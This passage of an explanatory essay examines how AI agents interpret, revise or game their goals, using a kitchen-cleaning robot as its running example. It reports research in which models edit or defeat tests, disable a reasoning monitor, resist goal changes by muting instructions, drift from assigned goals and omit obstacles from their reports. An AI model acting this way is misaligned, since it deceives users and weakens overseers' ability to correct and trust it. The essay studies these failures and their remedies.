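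Franklin and colleagues call this *model splintering*. The features that made up a concept used to occur together, and when they no longer do, it is no longer clear whether the concept applies. Their remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, developed both ideas. He treats a change of ontology as the extreme end of a range that starts with trivial cases, such as whether a car in a new colour is still a car.

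Armstrong illustrates the remedy with a robot that gets a reward for firing a laser at blue objects. As it learns more, it notices that the blue objects are mostly cancer cells that someone has dyed. The match isn't perfect, and the robot gets less reward when it fires too hard. Perhaps its designers wanted it to destroy cancer and used blue as a rough guide. The two readings recommend the same action for most targets, but not for all:

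| Target | "Destroy blue things" | "Destroy cancer cells" |
|---|---|---|
| Dyed cancer cell | Fire | Fire |
| Dyed healthy cell | Fire | Hold |
| Undyed cancer cell | Hold | Fire |
| Loose dye | Fire | Hold |

The robot should list the readings that fit its past rewards, notice when they lead to different actions, and then ask its programmers or act cautiously. Inverse reward design is based on the same observation, that several true rewards can fit one proxy. But acting cautiously could mean different things. Until it gets an answer, Armstrong's robot gently attacks everything that is a target under either reading, including healthy cells that have picked up the dye. Firing only at dyed cancer cells would be safer for the patient in the short run, but it would leave some of the cancer.

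In the kitchen, "no visible dirt" and "nothing that could make someone ill" might both be readings of "clean" that fit the robot's experience. Disinfecting the chopping board satisfies both and has little downside, so the robot hardly needs to choose between them. "No microbes" might also fit, but under that reading the robot would pour away the live yoghurt and the sourdough starter. The robot can't keep the starter alive and also rid it of microbes, so it should ask before touching it.

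In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says asking people to choose between readings of a goal is a stopgap for current systems. He thinks choosing between readings is often easier than coming up with the right one. If an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy, most of the work is already done.

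The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks how the robot would keep absurd readings off the list. His past behaviour fits a wish for a high bank balance, but it fits equally well a wish for a high balance until the blockchain, Bitcoin's growing public record of transactions, reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replies that there is no sign of such a reversal in people's behaviour, and that readings in which a preference flips would cancel out those in which it doubles. Filan objects that averaging a preference with its opposite leaves no preference at all. Armstrong then appeals to simplicity and to what people say about how their preferences should behave.

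That seems a good enough answer for the blockchain. But it partly depends on people already knowing which features matter, and a cook in 1600 would have thought invisible creatures on the chopping board as irrelevant as the blockchain seems to us. A rule that excluded every feature nobody had cared about before would have excluded microbes too.

### A coin in a different place

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward, but in these levels "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin". When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent often missed it and ran on to the end of the level.

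Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to separate the two. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there. A program called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these scenes with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The agent could then pursue the average of the two. Alternatively, a person could look at one typical picture of success for each and pick the right one. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

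| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right, with and without jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both readings | 65.4% |
| Agent after a person chose the coin reading | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin only because it is in the agent's path. The standard agent did only slightly better, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall even though it had the coin in plain view behind it. The agent that interpreted its goal as getting the coin turned back. Averaging the two interpretations of the goal produced half of the total improvement over the standard agent, without human help.

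Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but their best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They did not compare it with an agent trained with the coin in random places, so it is hard to know how many misses came from clumsy play and how many from pursuing the wrong goal.

A simpler remedy is to vary the training. In the experiment reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training on levels where they were spread over just the last fifth. But as with Alice's lava, the designer has to think of the variation first, so a training kitchen can't include hazards that nobody has discovered yet.

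### Birds on the wrong background

Image classifiers have the same difficulty. If every waterbird in a set of training photos is on water and every land bird is on land, a classifier can label every photo correctly using only the background. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls this a complete spurious correlation. More photos of the same kind won't help, because classifying by the bird and classifying by the background both fit them perfectly. The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) therefore learns several interpretations and chooses between them afterwards.

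The most recent version of ACE, described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), works in a similar way. It trains two classifiers together, and both must label the training photos correctly. They also receive unlabeled new photos, some of which show birds on the wrong background. The program finds the new photos on which the classifiers disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those photos. One classifier should end up tracking the bird and the other the background.

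The program needs a minimum estimate of how often the two cues disagree in the new photos. With 1,000 photos and an estimate of 10%, it pushes the classifiers to disagree on about 100. If the true figure were 5%, it would also push them to disagree on photos in which the cues agree. Some earlier methods make a stronger assumption. D-BAT, for example, trains the classifiers to disagree about every new photo.

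Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on Waterbirds, a standard set of photos in which a few training examples do show birds on the wrong background. They measured accuracy on the hardest group, the combination of bird and background that a classifier gets wrong most often. A classifier with standard training got 51.1% of that group right. One trained with ACE got 70.9% right with an estimate of 50%, but only 53.9% with an estimate of 10%, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the estimate. The researchers found a way to infer a suitable estimate from the new photos, but they used the correct answers to tune that method.

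They also used the correct test labels to decide which of the two classifiers was the bird classifier. The scores therefore measure whether the right reading was on the list, which Armstrong considers the harder part, but not whether a system could choose it. The list may also lack the right reading. Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something unrelated to either cue. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that using the second-best learning algorithm could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that adding more readings did not make up for the loss.

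In another test, ACE had to distinguish real successes from cases where someone had tampered with the measurements. It learned from trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and then saw unlabelled ones in which about 10% of the apparent successes were fake. A fake success is like a dirt sensor reading zero because its lens is smeared. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method, which looks for measurements that contradict each other. On the other, it did worse than that method but much better than simple baselines. ACE could be useful when tampering leaves no contradictions to find.

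*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) retrained two modern vision-language models on pictures with many kinds of misleading cue. As the training included more kinds, the models did better on kinds they had never seen but worse on ordinary pictures. A robot trained to rely less on appearances might similarly start making mistakes about ordinary dirt, such as crumbs.

These programs never had to adopt a new ontology, because the coin and the background were visible in the pixels from the start. The change was in how often two visible things occurred together. *OPINE-World* (2026) comes closer to the kitchen robot's problem. It describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the agent knows which actions are available but not what they do. The agent works out what kinds of object a game contains, writes a program to predict how they behave, and revises both as it plays. It also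 keeps a list of possible goals and leaves unresolved ones open. However, each game has a fixed winning condition, so the agent can find out that it guessed right, while a robot in a kitchen gets no such signal for the correct meaning of "clean".

### Whether "clean" can be translated

De Blanc's maps match two models by their structure. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a structural match is guaranteed to exist under certain conditions. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden concepts. One agent can be sure that its concept is definable in the other's terms if either part alone is enough to work out the concept's value and if, once that value is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. Without further assumptions, no weaker conditions give the same guarantee.

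The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any small region of the gas, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about a distant region from the motion of the molecules in this one. Any other model that fully explains why the regions agree must therefore contain enough information to calculate the temperature. This should be true of a quantum model too, so the problem facing de Blanc's agent may be less serious than he feared.

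"Clean" doesn't fit these conditions nearly as well. One corner of a chopping board can be spotless while another is wet with chicken juice, so you can't judge the whole board from one part. Wentworth and Lorell note that a concept of the required kind doesn't always exist.

Even a perfect translation of a goal into a new model may preserve the wrong thing. Armstrong told AXRP that the everyday idea of hot and cold has developed into two modern concepts, the physicist's temperature and the way heat feels to people. Someone who asks a robot to keep the living room warm probably wants it to feel warm, which also depends on draughts. Structure can show which concepts are available in the new model, but the robot needs to know why the person wanted warmth to choose between them.

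Robots that learn their concepts from people have an advantage here. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and that today's neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. A robot built on a current language model has been trained on text about salmonella, so its concept of a clean chopping board takes bacteria into account from the start and does not need to be revised for them later. De Blanc's example applies more strongly to robots whose designers write their ontologies by hand.

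Concepts learned from people don't help with questions those people haven't decided. Before heart surgery existed, nobody had needed to decide whether a patient whose heart was stopped for an operation was dead, so a machine could not have learned the answer from them. Similarly, suppose researchers discover that a popular cleaning spray leaves an invisible film that is bad for people with asthma. Whether a sprayed table is clean would then depend on a decision its owner hasn't made. The robot could explain the finding and ask her, but it shouldn't assume that her old instructions settle the question.

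### Whether goals always depend on a model

The blog post *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) argues that this problem affects every goal, because an agent evaluates its own model's descriptions of possible futures rather than the world itself. A goal therefore has no meaning apart from a model, and its meaning changes when the model improves. The post gives the example of a goal, set in 1950, to cure cancer. Doctors then regarded cancer as one disease, but researchers have since found hundreds of different ways in which cells go wrong, so the meaning of "cure" had to change too. Better predictions wouldn't settle what a goal means, because they describe what will happen, not what counts as success. A goal learned from people has the same problem, since it is a hypothesis that changes with the robot's model of those people.

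Decision theory gives the claim some support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility according to some model of the world. The theorem derives the utilities and the model together. But the paper also notes that one may be able to assign a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. The theorem therefore doesn't show what a goal inside an agent refers to.

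The argument is right about how a robot calculates, but it doesn't follow that the goal is about the model. A mother in 1800 who wanted a clean cup for her baby didn't know about bacteria, but she wanted the baby to stay well, so a contaminated cup wouldn't have been what she wanted, whether she knew it or not. Likewise, a cancer patient from 1950 could easily recognise that she had been cured. The old goal can keep its meaning when the model changes if something besides the model fixes what the goal refers to, such as the purpose behind it or a person who can judge the result.

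The post allows for this, since it accepts that an external anchor can keep a goal's meaning stable and denies only that intelligence or learning will supply one. That claim is weaker than the subtitle's claim that fixed goals "collapse", but more useful to someone building a robot. The post recommends limiting how an interpretation may change instead of trying to fix the goal forever, but it proposes no particular limits. For the kitchen robot, one limit might be that a new reading of "clean" must still protect the people who eat there, even when a looser reading would mean less work.

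## Agents that reinterpret a goal in their own favour

A robot that can revise its interpretation of "clean" can raise its score by cleaning the room or by lowering the standard the room has to meet. Lowering the standard is often less work. Whether the robot has a reason to do so depends on whether it scores the result by the original standard or the revised one.

### A counter with five units of residue

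In an invented example, a kitchen counter has 5 units of residue, and "clean" means at most 1. The robot loses 1 point for each unit it removes and gains 10 points if the counter ends up clean. If it removes 4 units, it scores 10 − 4 = 6.

The robot could instead redefine "clean" as at most 5 units and leave the counter alone. It would then score 10 by the revised standard, because the counter already counts as clean, but 0 by its present standard. Cleaning the counter scores 6, so a robot that judges by its revised standard redefines the word, while one that judges by its present standard cleans the counter.

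Both robots are right about how much residue there is. The dirt-dumping vacuum exploited a fixed measure, but here the robot replaces the measure. A better measure wouldn't help, because the robot could replace that one too.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove general versions of these results. Their agents can rewrite their own utility function, the rule they use to score outcomes. The paper describes three kinds of agent, which would treat the counter differently:

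| Agent | Standard it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a new standard would change its behaviour? | What it does about the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Not necessarily | Redefines "clean" |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Expects to score 6 whether or not it redefines "clean", so it may do either |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Cleans |

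In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it instead type a command setting its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent uses the command and then only has to make sure nobody reverses the change. A realistic agent foresees that it would play badly if any result satisfied it. It judges that outcome by its current utility function, which values winning, so it doesn't use the command.

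Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave its choices just as good by its original utility function. It might rewrite its code to run faster, for example. The proof assumes the agent knows what each change to itself would do, and it covers only changes to the utility function, not to the information that function receives. A realistic robot would keep its definition of "clean", but it might still smear its camera lens so that it sees no dirt.

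### The cost of keeping the present standard

Suppose the owner has a baby and tightens the standard to no residue. To obey, the robot has to remove all 5 units. Under its old standard, removing the fifth unit earns no credit, so obeying scores 10 − 5 = 5, while ignoring the owner scores 6. The robot therefore has a small reason to resist.

A small incentive can be enough to make the robot avoid new instructions. If it could mute its microphone beforehand and lose only 0.2 from its score, it would score 5.8 and never hear the new instruction. Muting would raise its expected score whenever the chance of a tighter standard was above 20%.

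The robot has a stronger incentive to resist a change to its goal when that goal is further from what its owner wants. Suppose the "residue" is flour, and she tells the robot to leave all of it because she is about to roll out pastry. By the old standard, obeying her scores 0 and wiping the flour away scores 6.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist if its designers specified the original utility function badly and want to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that collects rocks or diamonds. If the agent judges by its current reward function and foresees that the user might change that function, it will avoid the user and go on gathering rocks.

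This is especially a problem for a robot that is supposed to learn what "clean" means. If a realistic robot learns by replacing its utility function with a better one, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### Treating a new standard as evidence

One way to avoid this is to give the robot a fixed goal of meeting whatever standard the owner really has. Its beliefs about that standard can change, and "at most 1 unit" would only be its best guess. A new instruction is then evidence about the standard, much as a push on the coffee robot's arm was evidence about a missing feature.

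Suppose the robot thinks there is a 95% chance that the owner accepts 1 unit and a 5% chance that she wants none. Removing the last unit loses the robot 1 point but saves it 10 if she wants none. Removal is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that she wants none is above 10%, so the robot leaves the unit.

Then she says she wants no residue at all. If she states her own standard correctly 90% of the time, the chance that she wants no residue rises from 5% to 32% by Bayes' rule, so the robot removes the last unit. The robot also has no reason to mute the microphone, because hearing her state one standard or the other raises its average score from 5.5 to about 5.8.

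*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes this argument about a robot that could disable its own off switch. Because the robot is unsure what the person wants, it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misjudged the situation. It therefore benefits from leaving the switch working, provided the person isn't too irrational.

That condition matters because the robot can't always trust people to be rational, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. If the owner with the counter stated her standard correctly only 60% of the time, her instruction would raise the chance from 5% to just 7%, and the robot would ignore her. It would also ignore a 90% reliable owner if it had started out 99% sure that she accepted 1 unit. A robot that started out completely sure would learn nothing from her.

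*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper doesn't show that uncertainty is sufficient, and it leaves open how to choose the robot's starting beliefs, which determine whether the robot obeys in the counter example.

A robot could also misjudge the owner's reliability in a way that suits it. If it decides that she is tired and only 60% reliable tonight, it can skip the last unit and still claim to respect her wishes. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would gain nothing on average from fooling itself like this, but a trained system that has often earned reward for finishing early might learn to do it anyway.

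### Goals that give no reward for avoiding changes

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method that turns almost any goal into a *corrigible* version, which gives the robot no reason to avoid changes that people send through approved channels. The method doesn't require the robot to be uncertain, or even to have a goal that resembles what people want.

The method lets the robot refuse changes to its goal without penalty, but removes the benefit of doing so. Each action comes in two versions, one that refuses any change and one that accepts it. The robot calculates the value each action would have under its original goal if it refused changes, and receives that amount whichever version it picks. It also gets a small bonus for picking the accepting version.

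Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner will tighten the standard for the counter, and the bonus is 0.1:

| Choice | Worth by the old standard | Reward under Hudson's method |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, refusing changes | 6 | 6 |
| Clean, accepting changes | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Mute the microphone and clean, refusing changes | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Mute the microphone and clean, accepting changes | 5.8 | 5.9 |

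If the robot had no way to refuse a change, it would mute the microphone, because muting scores 5.8 and leaving it on scores 5.5. If the robot can refuse without penalty, muting is wasted effort, and the bonus then makes accepting the better choice. The robot gets the bonus for being willing to accept a change, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking the owner into making one.

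The robot must also maximise only the reward for its current choice. If it added up future rewards, it would again have a reason to protect its present goal. It can still plan ahead, because the value of each action already includes the later gains expected under the original goal.

For any original goal that doesn't include its own preservation, Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until a change arrives. Under this method, a robot also can't raise its reward by redefining "clean" for itself, because the reward arrives after it chooses an action but before it carries that action out.

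Hudson compared this method with simpler remedies in a small simulated world. An agent had to pass a tile that sometimes sent it a request to shut down, but it could first press a button to disable the tile. Forcing the agent to accept requests gives it a reason to press the button, and rewarding it for shutting down gives it a reason to seek requests out. Hudson's method usually produced the intended behaviour, and the other methods almost never did.

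The guarantee has practical limits. The method discourages the robot from blocking the channel only if blocking it has some downside for the robot. The robot can also do damage before anyone corrects it. It accepts bad changes as readily as good ones, so if a teenager can use the approved channel to loosen the standard to 5 units, the robot will stop cleaning the counter. The owner also can't correct a problem she doesn't know about, and Hudson relies on the original goal to make the robot keep her informed.

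Hudson tested the method on three language models by telling them to pass a set of programming tests that they could pass only by cheating. Another model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when Hudson described the corrigible version of the goal in their instructions, but they cheated about 90% of the time in both cases. The theory predicts this, because the method makes an agent accept correction without otherwise changing its behaviour.

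### When the tests contradict the task

Hudson took those programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which measured how often AI models exploit the checks on their work. The researchers started with ordinary tasks, each with a written description and a set of tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, with a test that passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passed every test had therefore disobeyed these instructions.

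OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on real software repairs in which one test contradicted the description. It passed 2.9% of single-file programming problems altered in the same way. The models edited the tests, wrote code that detected a particular test, or counted how often a function had run so that it could return different outputs for the same input. One of GPT-5's solutions created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text.

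Most of this behaviour is defeating the check rather than reinterpreting the goal. Writing a program that counts as equal to everything, for example, doesn't depend on any view of what the user meant. In one version of the benchmark, two tests require different answers to the same question, so no honest reading of the task could satisfy both. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the repair tasks in that version.

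A few cases come closer to reinterpreting the goal. Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop some database software from using two outdated setting names. The altered test expected the old name to take priority when both the old and new names were present. The model argued that the software should remain compatible with older programs, and gave the old name priority. It had turned "replace the old names" into "support both and prefer the old one", the reading that passed the test. Another AI model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Claude invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

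In another case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test that was wrong. It reversed the test and left a comment explaining why. The explanation was reasonable, but the model had been instructed not to edit the tests, and it should have stopped and reported the problem.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the rate of cheating. On the single-file problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, which asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests. When the instructions told it to stop if it found a flawed test, it cheated 1% of the time. Some of the cheating under loose instructions may therefore have happened because it was unclear whether the description or the tests had priority. Giving the models a way to hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the software repairs with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but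 had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These models are now old. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in staying within permissions, but a model could do that and still decide that half the job was enough.

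### Drifting away from a goal

A standard can also slip gradually. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its assigned goal over time. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund with a single goal, such as keeping its companies' carbon emissions low. They then used news articles and emails to push the models towards profit, without ever instructing them to change the goal.

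The researchers compared each run with one without that pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. They also measured drift through inaction, by counting the unsuitable shares that some models failed to sell when they should have returned from a temporary goal to their main one. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

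*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in seven newer models under this kind of pressure over 30 simulated quarters. But when these models took over a fund from an older model that had already drifted, several carried on in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Similarly, a new cleaning robot could adopt the careless habits of the one it replaced if it read the old robot's cleaning log.

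The models that inherited the drift often knew what the goal was. In one test, they put new money into the right companies but didn't sell the shares they already held in the wrong ones. They interpreted the goal correctly but didn't fully act on it, which is a different fault from redefining it.

Menon and colleagues did find one result that could involve interpretation. When they stated that the budget included shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini's adherence became perfect. They suggest that drift under the vaguer instructions may come from uncertainty, or from a biased reading that suits preferences the model already has. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by writing an instruction with two plausible readings, then swapping which one is easier to satisfy. An uncertain model should keep the same reading, while a biased one should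 switch to whichever is easier.

The opposite fault also appeared. When the researchers replaced the profit goal with an environmental one partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The models may not have noticed the change, so their behaviour may only resemble that of the counter robot that ignored its owner. A version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before answering usually adopted the new goal.

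Drift isn't always self-serving. In another test, a model's assigned goal was to move insured patients to the front of an emergency room queue, but it was under pressure to treat the sickest first. A model that gave in would have scored badly for drift, even though few patients would have objected to the change.

### Obstacles missing from the report

If a robot can't reach behind the toaster and reports that the counter is clean, its owner won't know whether it has redefined "clean" or left something out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described a similar problem. The two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce these omissions.

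The tests measure whether a model reports what it knows, so they don't show that it has changed its view of what the user wanted. But when a model leaves out what it knows, a convenient reinterpretation is much harder to catch. If a robot mentions the space behind the toaster, its owner can say whether that space matters.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. He expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will omit more in ordinary use than the tests suggest.

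Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release that model in October 2026, partly because in internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't always accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. The article also describes a trade-off between making a model persist when a task gets hard and keeping it within its authority. For example, making a cleaning robot persistent enough to finish a dirty counter may also lead it to unscrew the toaster from the wall.

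### Rules that people can inspect

If an agent keeps its interpretation of a goal in writing, people can see when that interpretation changes. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to robots through a constitution, a set of written rules for a robot's behaviour that a program amends automatically using generated cases.

Suppose, for example, that the constitution contains the rule "Remove all food from the counter." The program generates a case in which bread dough is rising on the counter, and people would want the robot to leave it there. The program therefore amends the rule by adding "unless someone is still using it". The next case is a puddle of juice around a chicken that someone is halfway through cutting up. The exception now protects the puddle too, so the program has to narrow the exception to the food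 itself.

As with TidyBot's written rules, the owner can read both amendments and delete either one. But if the same model generates the cases, chooses the right answer for each and rewrites the rule, the rule can reflect that model's bias even though it is written down.

Comparing the robot's verdicts with people's provides an independent check, and the share on which they agree is the *alignment rate*. But like KnowNo's success rate, this average can hide mistakes about raw meat. If, out of 100 verdicts, an amendment corrects six about crumbs but makes three about raw meat wrong, the alignment rate rises by three percentage points while the kitchen becomes more dangerous. The household should therefore check the hazardous cases separately, ideally with examples that were not given to the amending program.

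Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its language model, Claude. The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and includes guidance that Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

A robot can save itself work by reading an instruction too literally or too liberally. Told to "clean the counter", it might skip the splashback because nobody mentioned it, or decide that the owner really wants a pleasant kitchen and light a scented candle instead. Anthropic's guidance doesn't say which reading is right in a particular kitchen, so it relies on the model's judgement. But because Anthropic has published the guidance, people outside the company can point to behaviour that departs from it.

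Claude's constitution lists several Claude models as authors alongside the human lead authors. An agent that helps write its own standard could favour itself, which is a good reason for people to make the final decision. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that it is too early to make the document difficult to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. Easy amendment helps if people control the process, but it was the whole problem in the case of the robot with the counter.

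### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

Nobody can judge a new interpretation by its content alone, because a dishonest one can sound reasonable and a revision that saves the agent work may still be honest. It helps to look at how the agent arrived at the interpretation and what happened next.

A useful first check on a robot's new interpretation of "clean" is who gains from it. A robot that finds a chicken wrapper and decides to disinfect the counter has given itself more work, so convenience doesn't explain the change. Convenience might explain it if the robot decides that the space behind the toaster doesn't count. The company that runs the robot could also gain, since a looser standard lets the robot clean more homes in a day. But a gain is only grounds for suspicion, because an owner who never looks behind the toaster may be glad that the robot skips it.

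Her verdicts can help distinguish error from bias. Suppose she reviews 20 revisions that saved the robot work and 20 that added work, and rejects eight of the first group but only two of the second. A robot that was merely fallible would probably be wrong about equally often in both groups, so this record suggests a bias towards less work.

A robot should base a revision on evidence about the goal, not on how hard the goal is to reach. A chicken wrapper is evidence about what the counter needs, but the difficulty of reaching a space is not evidence about whether the owner wants it clean. The timing of a revision can also be revealing. In the database task, the argument for compatibility led to exactly the result that the altered test required. An honest agent might have made the same argument, but it should have been willing to make it even if the test had required the opposite result.

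The robot has to disclose its new interpretation early enough for someone to object. "I'm treating the area behind the toaster as outside the job" is useful before the robot puts its cloth away, but much less useful in a log that nobody reads until there is a problem. The robot should also say what obstacle prompted the change, since an owner who hears only the new definition may assume the robot chose it on its merits. Disclosure doesn't excuse every change. Sonnet 3.7 explained its edit to the faulty test, but it had no permission to make it.

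People can restore the old definition of "clean" in one sentence, but they can't always undo what the robot did under the new one. A robot that skipped wiping behind the toaster can do it tomorrow, but if it stopped disinfecting the counter after raw chicken, restoring the definition won't help someone who has already eaten from it. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests that developers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should ask first if the scope of the task changes substantially or if the next step is irreversible.

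A household could turn these tests into a simple rule that the robot may tighten its standard on its own but needs permission to loosen it. That would stop the robot from declaring 5 units of residue clean. But it would also let the robot bleach a wooden worktop to kill the last microbe, so the robot should also need permission for any revision that could damage something, even if the revision gives the robot more work.
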